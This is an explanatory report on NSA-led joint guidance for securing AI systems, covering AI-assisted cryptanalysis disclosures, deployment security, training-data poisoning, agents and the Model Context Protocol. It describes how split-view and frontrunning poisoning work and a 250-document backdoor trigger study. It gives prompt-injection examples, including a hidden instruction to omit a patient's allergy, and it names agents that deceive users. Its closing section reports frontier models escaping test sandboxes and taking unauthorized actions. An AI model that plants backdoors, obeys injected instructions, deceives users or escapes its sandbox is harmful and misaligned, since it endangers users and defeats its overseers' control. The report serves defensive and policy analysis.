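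Developers had already shown that AI models could help find such weaknesses. According to Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation*, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had helped improve attacks on HAWK, an experimental method for digital signatures, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic said that nobody needed to change a working system, but HAWK's developers withdrew it from the US standards process the next day. Claude developed the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A developer may therefore have to decide whom to tell about a discovery before it knows whether the discovery is real.

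On 30 November Anthropic published further results on post-quantum cryptography, the newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break many current codes if someone built a large enough one. Using unreleased Claude models, the company had found a faster way for a quantum computer to solve some of the mathematical problems behind two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The method was faster only for keys much larger than anyone uses, and far slower than existing methods at real key sizes, according to Anthropic's post in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). Anthropic still considered both standards among the strongest available, but said the results lowered its long-term confidence in the type of mathematics they share. Outside experts also saw little immediate danger. Christopher Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of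 Michigan, said Anthropic had found no improved attack on the standards themselves, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*.

Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA issued a much more urgent warning. It said that frontier companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", as quoted in The Post Millennial's *NSA warns US to switch to PQC encryption NOW*. The agency called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". It did not name the companies or the affected systems.

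The NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, starting with a list of where they use older methods, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. They should also be able to replace one method with another quickly. If they cannot fix a system at once, they should isolate and monitor it, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The warning came 30 days before 1 January 2027, the existing deadline for new purchases for national security systems to meet the stricter standard.

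The NSA also signed a calmer statement that day with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that coordinates cyber policy. The three bodies confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. After consulting the companies, they concluded that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography, according to the NSA. They still called on industry and government to upgrade their systems quickly. They promised to give operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and banks, the information they need to do so, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

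Reuters reporters could not reconcile the two statements, according to *Do not ignore this* (2026). Both could be true, because a weakness that is serious for some systems might not be immediate, for instance if attackers needed several years to exploit it, and might not be widespread if it affected only one method. Even so, a company deciding how much to spend that month would have found it hard to know which statement to follow.

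Late that evening Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a two-sentence joint statement. According to ETV Bharat, they strongly supported the government's guidance, urged organizations to move to the US post-quantum standards "as soon as possible", and said they were helping others do so. They did not describe the discoveries. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, was more open. He wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and could not yet give all the details, according to The Standard's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026). He did not say who had briefed it. He later deleted at least one of his more alarming posts and wrote that there was still time.

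It remained unclear what the companies had found. Some experts concluded that the NSA did not mean Anthropic's published papers, because it referred to systems in use. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had found the flaws and that RSA, one of the most widely used cryptographic methods, was not affected, according to The Standard. But Prince had told someone online to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, another common method, was vulnerable, Reuters reported in *Do not ignore this*. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre, gave the NSA's account some independent support. He said the discovery was "new" and "valid" but posed no immediate danger, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

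The New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to stay within a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied this by 4 December.

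If the report is accurate, the companies were dealing with the NSA well before the public knew of any problem. One good reason for such secrecy is that publishing a flaw before people can repair it helps attackers. CBS News also noted that hackers might steal new codebreaking methods from the AI companies themselves. But secrecy makes it harder for outside experts to check the claims. On 20 November, according to Coin Insider, Peikert had urged AI companies to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models and to publish failed attacks as well as successful ones. He argued that uncertainty about what the models could do was already doing damage, since it might push people to abandon methods that were still safe.

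## What does the 2024 guidance on deploying AI systems tell organisations to do?

The center's first guidance, NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), is for organizations that run an AI model someone else built. Most of its advice is ordinary computer security for the servers that run the model, such as separate networks, strong logins and regular patching. A smaller part covers the model itself, including how to check a model file before running it and how to protect the weights from theft. The advice is voluntary, and there is little public evidence of how many organizations follow it.

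### Authors and intended readers

The center published the guidance on 15 April 2024 with six other bodies: CISA, the FBI, the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) encouraged organizations to apply the advice but did not order them to.

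The NSA (2024) said in a press release that it intended the guidance for national security systems and military suppliers, but that the advice also suits "anyone bringing AI capabilities into a managed environment", especially where attackers have a lot to gain. But the agencies wrote it mainly for organizations that host a model on their own premises or in a private cloud, meaning servers reserved for one customer. It doesn't cover a law firm whose staff use a chatbot through a web browser, because another company runs the chatbot. For the design and development of AI systems, the agencies refer readers to guidelines that several of them published in 2023.

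The agencies give no prices or timetable, so each operator has to work out the burden of each measure, which is usually mostly staff time and inconvenience.

### Securing the deployment environment

The first part of the guidance covers the people, computers and networks around the model. The agencies want whoever is responsible for the organization's cybersecurity to be responsible for the AI system's security too. Otherwise a data science team might set up a model on a server that the security staff don't know about, and so don't patch or monitor. A department outside IT that wants to run a model should first confirm with the IT service that the servers meet the organization's standards. This check costs little but may delay the department.

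The agencies also tell operators to require a threat model from the system's main developer. This is a written account of who might attack the system, how they might do it and which defenses exist, and it helps the operator decide which attacks to prepare for. A bank that pays for a model can demand one in the contract, but someone who downloads an open-weight model for free has no contract and often nobody to ask. Even a paying customer may be unable to check what the developer writes. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, organizations that deploy other companies' AI cannot reliably assess those companies' security.

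Network segmentation means dividing a network so that a break-in in one part does not give access to the rest. The agencies advise a protected boundary between the AI system and the organisation's other computers, with a firewall that allows only approved connections. If a clerk opens a malicious attachment, the attacker then cannot go straight from her laptop to the model's server. The main drawback is that someone has to update the firewall rules whenever a new application needs the model.

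The guidance also recommends zero trust, in which the operator assumes that an intruder is already inside the network and checks every request, wherever it comes from. This helps against dishonest employees and intruders with stolen passwords, who are already past the outer firewall. It is probably the most expensive advice in this part to follow, because older software often cannot check a user's identity at every step and the organisation may have to replace it.

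Several smaller measures limit the damage from a break-in:

- Running the model in a container or virtual machine, which are sealed-off software environments, makes it harder for malicious code in the model file to reach other systems. It takes some skill to set up and can slow the model down.
- Patching the graphics processors, as well as the ordinary software, closes known flaws. The operator may have to stop the model while staff install a patch.
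- Encrypting the weights, outputs and logs makes a stolen disk useless without the key. The agencies recommend keeping keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that the operator has to buy and maintain.
- Logins that resist phishing, for example with a physical security key, defeat fake login pages. Staff will lose some of the keys.

The operator should also be able to block a suspicious user immediately or cut off all incoming connections to the model. An organization that depends on the model needs another way to do the work before it can comfortably cut off those connections.

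### Protecting the model and its interface

The second part begins by noting that models are software and may contain flaws or malicious code. The agencies therefore advise operators to inspect a new model in a separate, secure development area before running it on their main systems.

One check uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. If an attacker alters the file, its hash no longer matches the one the publisher posted. A digital signature also shows who issued the file. Both checks take minutes, but they show only that the operator has the publisher's file, so a harmful model from the publisher would still pass both. The agencies also recommend scanners that look for malicious code in models, "if and when available". The NSA and its partners later published separate advice on the AI supply chain, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks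 in new cybersecurity guidance*.

The operator should retest the model after any modification, including by deliberately trying to make it fail. It should also keep the last version known to be good, so that it can restore that version quickly if an update causes trouble or an attacker tampers with the model. Testing is more expensive than storing old versions because it requires people who can design good tests.

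Other programs usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which accepts questions and returns answers. The agencies want the API to check who is asking and what that person may do, so that strangers can't use the model. They also want the operator to check all input, partly because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. These checks are only a partial defense. A filter can remove strange characters or known tricks, but a malicious instruction in plain English looks much like any other sentence. A strict filter will also reject some harmless questions.

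The operator should log inputs, outputs, errors and "intermediate states", meaning what the system computes between question and answer. These logs can reveal someone who is slowly extracting training data or collecting thousands of answers to copy the model. But a large language model's intermediate states could take up enormous amounts of storage, and the agencies do not specify how many to keep. The logs may also contain everything users type, so they need protection too.

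Someone also has to read the alerts. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 66% of security operations teams could not keep pace with their alerts. The figure covers security teams in general, but a team that is already behind will gain little from more alerts.

The agencies give the weights a section of their own and recommend three kinds of protection:

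- The API should return only what the task requires. This makes model inversion harder, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from the model's answers. The drawback is that honest users may lose useful details, such as how confident the model is.
- The operator should protect the hardware where feasible, by disabling connections it does not need and guarding against side channels. These are unintended leaks, such as electromagnetic signals or power use, that can give away what a computer is processing. Few organizations outside defense and intelligence will have the expertise for this.
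- The weights should sit in a vault, a separate restricted network zone or a hardware security module. Elsewhere the agencies suggest two-person control, so that nobody can reach the weights alone. This stops a single bribed or deceived administrator, but it slows urgent repairs.

Encryption and storage rules do not fully protect a model's weights while the model is running. To answer questions, a server has to load the weights into memory in a form it can use, and an intruder who controls that server may be able to copy them from there.

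### Operating and maintaining the system

The third part covers daily operation. The operator should give people access based on their role or, preferably, on several attributes such as role, department and device. This limits what a thief can do with one employee's password, but someone has to update the permissions whenever people change jobs. Administrators should log in from computers they use for nothing else, so that malware in an email attachment cannot reach their most powerful accounts. The organisation then has to buy and maintain a second machine for each administrator. The agencies also recommend security training for users, administrators and developers.

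The guidance tells organisations to have outside experts audit the system and try to break into it before it goes live. These experts may find mistakes that its builders missed, but they charge for their time and may delay the launch. The agencies' sources for this advice include *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, a paper by Michael Feffer and colleagues, so the agencies presumably knew that experts dispute how much such testing proves.

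The agencies advise operators to treat a new version of a model almost like a new model, and to run a full evaluation of its accuracy, performance and security before putting it into use. Testing can catch an update that removes a safeguard or makes the answers worse. It also delays the update, which leaves the system exposed for longer if the update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using.

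Backups should be immutable, meaning that nobody can change them. Intruders then cannot erase the logs of their actions, and ransomware cannot destroy the only copy of the system. The agencies also want operators to irretrievably delete leftover models, training material and keys once a process that exposes them ends, so that thieves cannot find old copies.

These two pieces of advice can conflict, because an operator who has to delete a model cannot simply remove it from an unchangeable backup. One solution is to encrypt each item with its own key and destroy the key when the item must be deleted, but the agencies do not explain how to combine the two measures.

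### A hospital group's first week

The following invented case shows the advice in use. A group of six hospitals downloads an open-weight language model to summarize referral letters and runs it on its own servers. Hospitals are a good test because attackers have much to gain from breaching them. Alabdulkarim (2026), writing for the American Hospital Association, lists patient data, clinical systems and connected medical devices among the things hospitals must protect. The agencies do not say what order to take the steps in, so the order used here is one reasonable choice.

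On Monday the group's head of security takes responsibility for the model. Her team looks for a threat model from the developer but finds only a web page about the model's features. The team writes its own threat model in an afternoon, using two public catalogs of attacks on AI that the agencies cite, from the nonprofits MITRE and OWASP.

An engineer downloads the model to an isolated machine with no access to patient records. She compares its hash with the publisher's to check whether anyone swapped the file in transit. Some older file formats can contain code that runs when the model is loaded, so she chooses a format that stores only the weights. She scans the file anyway and keeps a copy of the hash elsewhere.

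None of this would reveal a backdoor, a hidden behavior that someone has trained into the model and that a rare phrase triggers. On Wednesday, testers feed the model invented letters and try to make it leave out drug allergies or reveal its instructions. They will probably find some weaknesses but could easily miss a backdoor, because they would have to guess the phrase.

On Thursday the team moves the model to a server on its own part of the network. Only the hospitals' records software can connect to the server, so an attacker who has taken over a receptionist's computer cannot reach the model directly. The server cannot open connections to the internet, which makes it hard for any malicious code that got past Tuesday's checks to send patient data out.

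On Friday the team secures the interface. Doctors log in with security keys and can request summaries only for patients whose records they are allowed to see. An alert goes off if one account sends thousands of similar questions, which may mean somebody is extracting data. The team also adds a filter for prompt injection. Suppose a referral letter contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, not to mention the patient's penicillin allergy. The filter may detect the invisible text but miss the same instruction in an ordinary sentence, so a doctor still has to compare the summary with the letter.

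The stored weights need little secrecy at first, because anyone can download the same model. The team mainly has to make sure that nobody has changed them, which it can do by recomputing the hash every night. If the hospitals later train the model further on old patient letters, the new weights may retain names and diagnoses that a thief would want. The team should then encrypt the weights, lock the key in a hardware security module, require two people to approve any copy and delete leftover training files.

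A defense supplier could follow the same steps. If it had trained the model on designs for military equipment, it would need to tightly restrict access to the weights from the start.

One week is probably too short even for the hospitals, because an outside security test may take weeks to arrange and the group might have to order the hardware module. If the doctors start using the model on Friday evening, some of the advised protection will not yet be in place.

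### Ordinary security and advice specific to AI

The agencies link many of their measures to the Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a minimum set of protections that CISA and the standards agency NIST recommend to every organization. The links cover the measures on firewalls, logins, encryption, logging and backups, but none of the measures for validating a model. This gives a rough idea of how much of the advice is ordinary security practice. The guidance ends with eight especially important measures, of which only three are mainly about AI: reviewing where a model comes from, validating it before use and protecting its weights.

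Ordinary security is a sensible place to start, because an attacker who can steal an administrator's password doesn't need a clever attack on the model. A more recent CISA alert, reported in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), supports this. CISA found that AI tools that carry out attacks largely by themselves made attackers faster and let them attack more targets, but did not change their techniques or the weaknesses they look for. Firewalls and patches therefore still help, although defenders have less time to install patches.

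Experienced security staff will learn most from the advice on model files, weights and attempts to extract data by questioning the model. The agencies are also least exact on these topics. They recommend testing for robustness but name no test or passing score. A new version must perform "within acceptable limits", but the operator has to set those limits. The agencies do not describe what a good threat model contains, although they cite works that can help.

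The agencies also leave organizations to set their own priorities. They note that not every measure will suit every organization and that operators should adapt the advice to their own risks. A large military contractor can do that, but it is harder for a supplier with two IT administrators, which cannot maintain two-person control when one of them is on vacation. A short list of what to do first and what could safely wait would have helped such a supplier.

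### Reception and evidence of use

IT Brew's *NSA rolls out security guidance for companies using AI systems* (2024) soon summarized the advice for IT staff, and the National Law Review did the same for lawyers. Neither summary is evidence of whether the advice works.

Few assessments of the guidance have been published. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) compared 16 security frameworks with a list of 193 threats to systems in which several AI agents work together. They placed the NSA's guidance in the lower tier. They found it strongest where ordinary IT controls apply to AI, but it had no advice on how far one agent should trust another.

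The result is weak evidence against the guidance. The researchers deliberately left out threats that also affect a single model, which are the ones the agencies were addressing. They used generative AI to draft the list of threats, and one certified specialist did the initial expert review. Their summary also seems inconsistent, because they report that no framework covers most of the threats in any category, yet give the best one 65.3% coverage overall. The study is more useful as a sign that the 2024 advice is incomplete for newer systems.

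Salahuddin and his co-authors cite the guidance in their study of public bodies, but it is not one of the five frameworks they test. No well-known experiment or survey compares break-ins at organisations that followed the advice with break-ins at those that did not.

The evidence of adoption mostly shows that people passed the guidance on. A day after the guidance was released, the American Hospital Association's *H-ISAC TLP White Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) advised members who use AI to become familiar with it. The website of the Illinois body that regulates lawyers includes *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in a guide to implementing AI. The advice reached people well beyond defense, but neither example shows that a hospital or law firm changed its systems. Some organizations may have followed it without saying so, since few companies publish details of their defenses.

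### What a frontier developer could use

Frontier developers are not the main audience, because they build their own models, but they also run them, so much of the advice on operation applies to them. The most relevant parts are probably those on model weights, which the agencies call "the essence of the AI system". These parts cover two-person control, isolated storage, hardware protection and monitoring for insiders who behave oddly.

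The agencies tell operators to monitor the interface for attempts to collect a model's responses in bulk, which is useful against distillation. These attempts are harder to detect on a public service with millions of users than in a hospital, because a rival can spread its questions over many accounts and some honest customers also send huge numbers of questions.

The advice fits a research laboratory less well. A hospital can lock away a finished model, but a developer's researchers may need to open, change and copy unfinished models every day, and requiring two people for each copy could slow their work badly. The agencies also offer little advice on securing the large groups of computers on which developers train models. In October 2026, CISA and the NSA published voluntary advice for frontier developers, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent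 testing for frontier AI systems*. It is harder to say whether any of these measures would stop a determined foreign intelligence service.

Developers also benefit when their customers follow the guidance. If a developer lets the Pentagon or a military supplier host its model, the weights are only as safe as that customer's servers. The developer could use the contract to require the guidance's measures for protecting weights. Customers, in turn, are likely to ask the developer for a threat model.

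### What agents have changed

The 2024 guidance mainly covers models that receive a question and return an answer. Many organizations now use agents, systems in which a language model can also take actions, such as sending email or changing a database. *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and partners including the NSA, describes agents as language models with added tools, outside data, memory, planning and permission to act. Some agents can also create other agents to do part of the work.

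These additions make prompt injection more serious. In the hospital example, a malicious letter could at worst produce a bad summary, which a doctor might notice. If the hospitals let the same model book appointments and edit records, the letter could cause it to cancel an operation or change a prescription. Returning to an earlier version of the model, which the agencies advised in 2024, would not undo either action.

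Agents also make access control harder. An agent may log in once and then work for hours with permissions that nobody checks again, according to Kovalsky in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*. He gives the example of Drift, an AI sales chat agent connected to the customer databases of many companies. In August 2025 attackers stole the digital tokens that gave Drift its access and used them to take data from more than 700 organizations, without needing to attack the model or steal its weights. Kovalsky works for Netskope, a security company with a commercial interest in such warnings, but the case illustrates how an operator that had carefully protected a model in 2024 could still lose data through the tokens its agent used.

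Segmentation also helps less when the agent's job is to move information between systems. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* notes that the constant flow of information between AI and other software blurs the usual defensive boundaries. If a firewall rule lets the agent reach the email server, an attacker who controls the agent can reach it too.

The 2024 guidance relies on human oversight in several places, such as when an operator automates its defenses. When the system is an AI agent, human approval can become a formality. Nguyen and colleagues describe a button labeled "Schedule follow-up emails" that runs five tools, one of which searches 50,000 customer records. The person who clicks it may not know what she has approved, and after a hundred such requests she may stop reading them.

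The agencies' 2026 advice is accordingly more cautious than their 2024 guidance, which explained how to run AI safely even in places that attackers value highly. The 2026 advice recommended using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and never giving them broad access. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* quotes the agencies as saying that, until security practices mature, organizations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Under that advice, the hospitals could keep their tool for summarizing letters, with a doctor checking the results, but should not let an agent edit patient records.

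## What do the other joint guidance documents cover?

The other documents cover how to build AI systems securely, how to protect the data they learn from, and how to use AI agents and AI in industrial equipment. The newest, from October 2026, covers what developers should do when their own agents act without permission. The center wrote or helped write three of the seven documents below. Other agencies led the remaining four, and the NSA added its name.

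| Date | Title | Lead | NSA's part | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 2023 | *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | UK National Cyber Security Centre, with CISA | NSA co-signed | Developers, providers and owners of AI systems |
| Jan. 2024 | *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* | Australian Cyber Security Centre | NSA co-signed | Organizations that use AI |
| May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | The center | Center wrote it with partners | Organizations that train or run AI on important data |
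| Dec. 2025 | *Principles for the Secure Integration of AI in Operational Technology* | CISA and Australian Cyber Security Centre | NSA co-signed | Operators of industrial equipment |
| April 2026 | *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | Australian Cyber Security Centre | NSA co-signed | Organizations that use AI agents |
| May 2026 | *Model Context Protocol: Security Design Considerations* | The center | Center wrote it | Organizations that connect AI to other software |
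| Oct. 2026 | *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* | CAISSI | Center co-wrote it | Organizations that train or test highly capable agents |

On its *News & Highlights* page, the NSA credits the center by name with *AI Data Security* but describes the NSA as "joining" others in the guidance on operational technology. The center's staff may also have helped with the co-signed documents, but they are weak evidence of what the center itself can do.

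### The first two documents

The British and American agencies published their guidelines two months after Nakasone announced the center, and agencies from 18 countries endorsed them. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Their main principle is that suppliers of AI systems should take responsibility for their customers' security, because customers usually cannot inspect or change the model. The advice is fairly general. For example, developers should test a model's security before releasing it, but they must decide which tests to run and what result is good enough.

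Australian guidance published in January 2024 is aimed at customers. It briefly describes the main threats and gives managers questions to ask before adopting an AI system. One of its examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot released on Twitter in 2016 that learned from its conversations. Users deliberately fed it abusive messages, it began repeating them, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Microsoft noticed quickly because the users poisoned Tay's data openly. A more careful attacker would try to change a model's behavior without anyone noticing, which is one of the main risks covered in *AI Data Security*.

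### The three risks in "AI Data Security"

The center published this guidance on 22 May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies describe three areas of risk:

- Data supply chain: an organization obtains data from outside, and somebody may have tampered with it before it arrived.
- Maliciously modified data: somebody changes data to mislead the model. Under this heading the agencies also discuss honest faults, such as duplicate records and unrepresentative samples, which can distort a model in similar ways.
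- Data drift: the data that a system receives in use gradually stop resembling the data it learned from.

Drift can happen without an attacker. If a hospital trains a model on images from one type of scanner and then buys another that produces brighter images, the model may start making mistakes even though nobody has changed it.

It can be hard for an operator to tell drift from poisoning because both make a model's answers worse. A slow decline usually suggests drift and a sudden drop suggests tampering, but an attacker could also cause a slow decline by making small changes over many months. Retraining the model on recent data, the usual remedy for drift, gives an attacker another chance to insert poisoned data.

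### How an attacker poisons web data

The agencies describe two ways to tamper with training data from the web that are cheap and need no break-in.

Split-view poisoning exploits the way some image collections work. The people who compile the collection publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, and every developer who uses the list downloads the images from those addresses. An attack could go as follows:

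1. A compiler finds a harmless photograph of a stop sign on a small website and adds its address to the list.
2. The website's owner stops paying for the domain name, and the domain goes back on sale.
3. An attacker buys the domain and puts a different image at the old address.
4. A developer downloads the collection a year later and trains a model on the attacker's image, with the caption for the original.

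In split-view poisoning, the person who compiles a dataset and the developer who later downloads it see different content at the same web address. The agencies estimate that an attacker can often buy enough control of a dataset to poison it for about $1,000, and for as little as $60 in the case of COYO-700M.

The $60 figure comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), in which Carlini, Jagielski, Choquette-Choo and colleagues calculated the cost of buying expired domains that held 0.01% of a collection's images, or about 70,000 images in a collection of 700 million. The researchers bought some domains and confirmed that people were still downloading from them, but they did not serve altered images or train a model on any. They relied on earlier experiments for the claim that 0.01% could be enough. The $60 would have covered only the domains, and an attacker would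 still have had to design images that worked.

Frontrunning poisoning exploits predictable timing. Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a known schedule, and many developers train on these copies. An attacker can insert a false statement shortly before the copying program reaches an article. Even if a volunteer editor removes the statement twenty minutes later, the published copy still contains it. Carlini and his co-authors estimated that an attacker could poison about 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles this way if nobody took countermeasures, and the agencies repeat that figure. Wikipedia could make the attack harder by copying articles in a random order or by waiting to see whether editors reverse a recent change.

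A developer that gathers pages from the whole web can't rely on a compiler or volunteer editors. It can require several independent websites to agree before accepting a claim, but an attacker can set up several websites that make the same claim.

### What hashes, signatures and provenance records can do

ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) summarizes the guidance, highlighting data provenance, digital signatures and trusted infrastructure. The agencies also recommend hashes, which the center had already advised operators to use to check model files.

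Hashes work well against split-view poisoning of image collections. The compiler hashes each image when adding it to the list and publishes the hashes with the addresses. A developer that downloads an image hashes it again and discards it if the two hashes differ. This check catches an attacker's replacement, but it also rejects many images that were changed for harmless reasons, such as photographs a website compressed to save space.

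A hash is useful only if the developer can trust the published value. An attacker who takes over the compiler's website can replace both the data and the hashes. Digital signatures solve this problem. The compiler signs the list of hashes with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the signature with a mathematically linked public key. Without the private key, the attacker can still alter the list but cannot produce a valid signature for it. The agencies recommend signatures that can withstand quantum computers, because a dataset may stay in use for many years.

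Provenance records show where each piece of data came from, who changed it and when. The agencies want organizations to sign these records and keep them in a ledger that lets people add entries but not delete them. The records are most useful after something goes wrong. If a developer learns in June that a supplier's March data delivery was poisoned, it can look up which models it trained on that data and remove the data before training the next model.

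None of these methods shows that data are accurate. If an attacker inserts a false statement into a Wikipedia article just before the copy is made, Wikipedia will compute a correct hash of the false article and could sign it in good faith. A provenance record would correctly show that the article came from Wikipedia. The methods protect data only after someone has vouched for them, and nobody vouches for most web pages.

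### How few documents are enough

At least for simple attacks, later evidence contradicts researchers' once-common assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training data. That assumption was mildly reassuring because larger models learn from more data, so an attacker would need more poisoned documents.

Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, among others. They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and gave the larger models proportionately more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. Each began with an extract from an ordinary document, followed by a short trigger phrase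 and then random words. The researchers wanted the models to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not reliably with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no noticeable protection. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training text. The researchers would have needed about 60 times as much poisoned text to reach 0.01%, the share in the earlier work on images. This comparison is rough because the earlier work concerned a different kind of model.

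An attacker who can publish web pages can easily write 250 documents. Getting them into a developer's training data is harder because developers filter what they collect, and the researchers added the documents themselves. They also tested an easy goal, making a model produce gibberish, which is a nuisance. A spy would rather have a model that writes subtly insecure code, and that may take more documents. Frontier models are also far larger than 13 billion parameters, and later training might weaken the effect.

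The experiment still makes the agencies' recommendation to search training data for statistical anomalies look weaker, because 250 documents among hundreds of millions barely affect the statistics. Developers are better off checking where each document came from, although they often can't do that confidently for text scraped from the open web.

### Industrial equipment, agents and tools

The three documents that followed concern AI that does more than answer questions. In December 2025 the agencies gave advice on using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and production lines. A wrong answer from an AI system there can injure someone or cut off a town's water, so the agencies advised operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions and not to leave such decisions to language models. They also preferred designs in which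 the equipment sends data out to the AI system, so that the system needs no permanent inbound connection.

Attackers use AI against the same equipment. In August 2026 the NSA and other agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts to examine Siemens controllers, which run industrial machinery, and disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. Soon afterward the NSA published advice on basic security measures, including listing every device on a network and installing patches. According to ExecutiveGov, the agency said attackers were using AI to automate every stage of a break-in.

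The April 2026 guidance on agents, whose cautious advice was to keep them to low-risk tasks, also set out what can go wrong. The NSA (2026) listed five kinds of risk:

- Privilege: if an agent has more access than it needs, an attacker who takes control of it can do more damage.
- Design and configuration: a careless setup leaves openings that a better one would not.
- Behavior: the agent may pursue its goal in a way nobody intended, or deceive the people who use it.
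- Structure: connections between agents and other systems give attackers more ways in.
- Accountability: people may be unable to work out afterward which part of the system made a decision and why.

Of these subjects, behavior was the least familiar to security agencies. The April 2024 guidance treated outsiders attacking or stealing the model as the main danger, but an agent that deceives its users can do harm without any outsider's involvement.

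In May 2026 the center issued its own advice on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a set of rules for connecting AI systems to other software. According to Reed Smith's *What is MCP?*, Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024. It lets an AI tool retrieve documents, query databases or start actions in other programs. A company can use it to connect its assistant to its calendar and its accounts without writing new code for every pair of programs. Anthropic later gave the protocol to a foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

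The center warned that adoption of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had outpaced its security, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*. A connected program usually describes its functions in text that the model reads. An attacker who controls the program can hide instructions in that description, and a correct password between the two programs does not stop this. In NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the center called ordinary protections such as authentication necessary but insufficient, and described gaps that need to be closed before organizations can safely use MCP in "security-critical environments".

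The center wrote the sheet mainly for AI developers' customers, organizations that use MCP in areas such as finance, law and software development. These organizations can limit what they connect, but they cannot fix the protocol. That is largely up to the foundation and the companies that build on MCP, so AI developers also had reason to read the sheet.

### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, CAISSI, the center and CISA published ten practices for organizations that train or evaluate AI agents. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Johnson called the document the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test models. The April guidance came earlier, so the National Law Review was wrong to call the October document the first government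 effort to help designers and deployers reduce the risks of agents.

The guidance was prompted by several frontier developers admitting over the summer that their models had escaped from test environments, according to The Vanguard USA. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, such as the model-sharing company Hugging Face or an Australian government health portal. Anthropic's models had been told that they were in an offline simulation, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. The co-founder puts the true number of incidents at more than 80, but that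 is a personal tally.

The incidents probably explain the document's narrow focus better than they explain its origin. The White House had already asked NIST in July 2025 to add AI to the government's incident-response advice, and NIST held a workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Members of a NIST-run industry consortium also commented on the practices, ExecutiveGov reported.

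*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, describes its practices as voluntary. The agencies wrote it primarily for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents "on long-horizon tasks with limited human supervision", but say the practices may also suit organizations that deploy such agents. CISA particularly had in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, which usually only their developers and a few testers can use. Broadly, the technical advice is to limit what agents can reach, watch what they do, stop them quickly and fix the weakness before restarting them.

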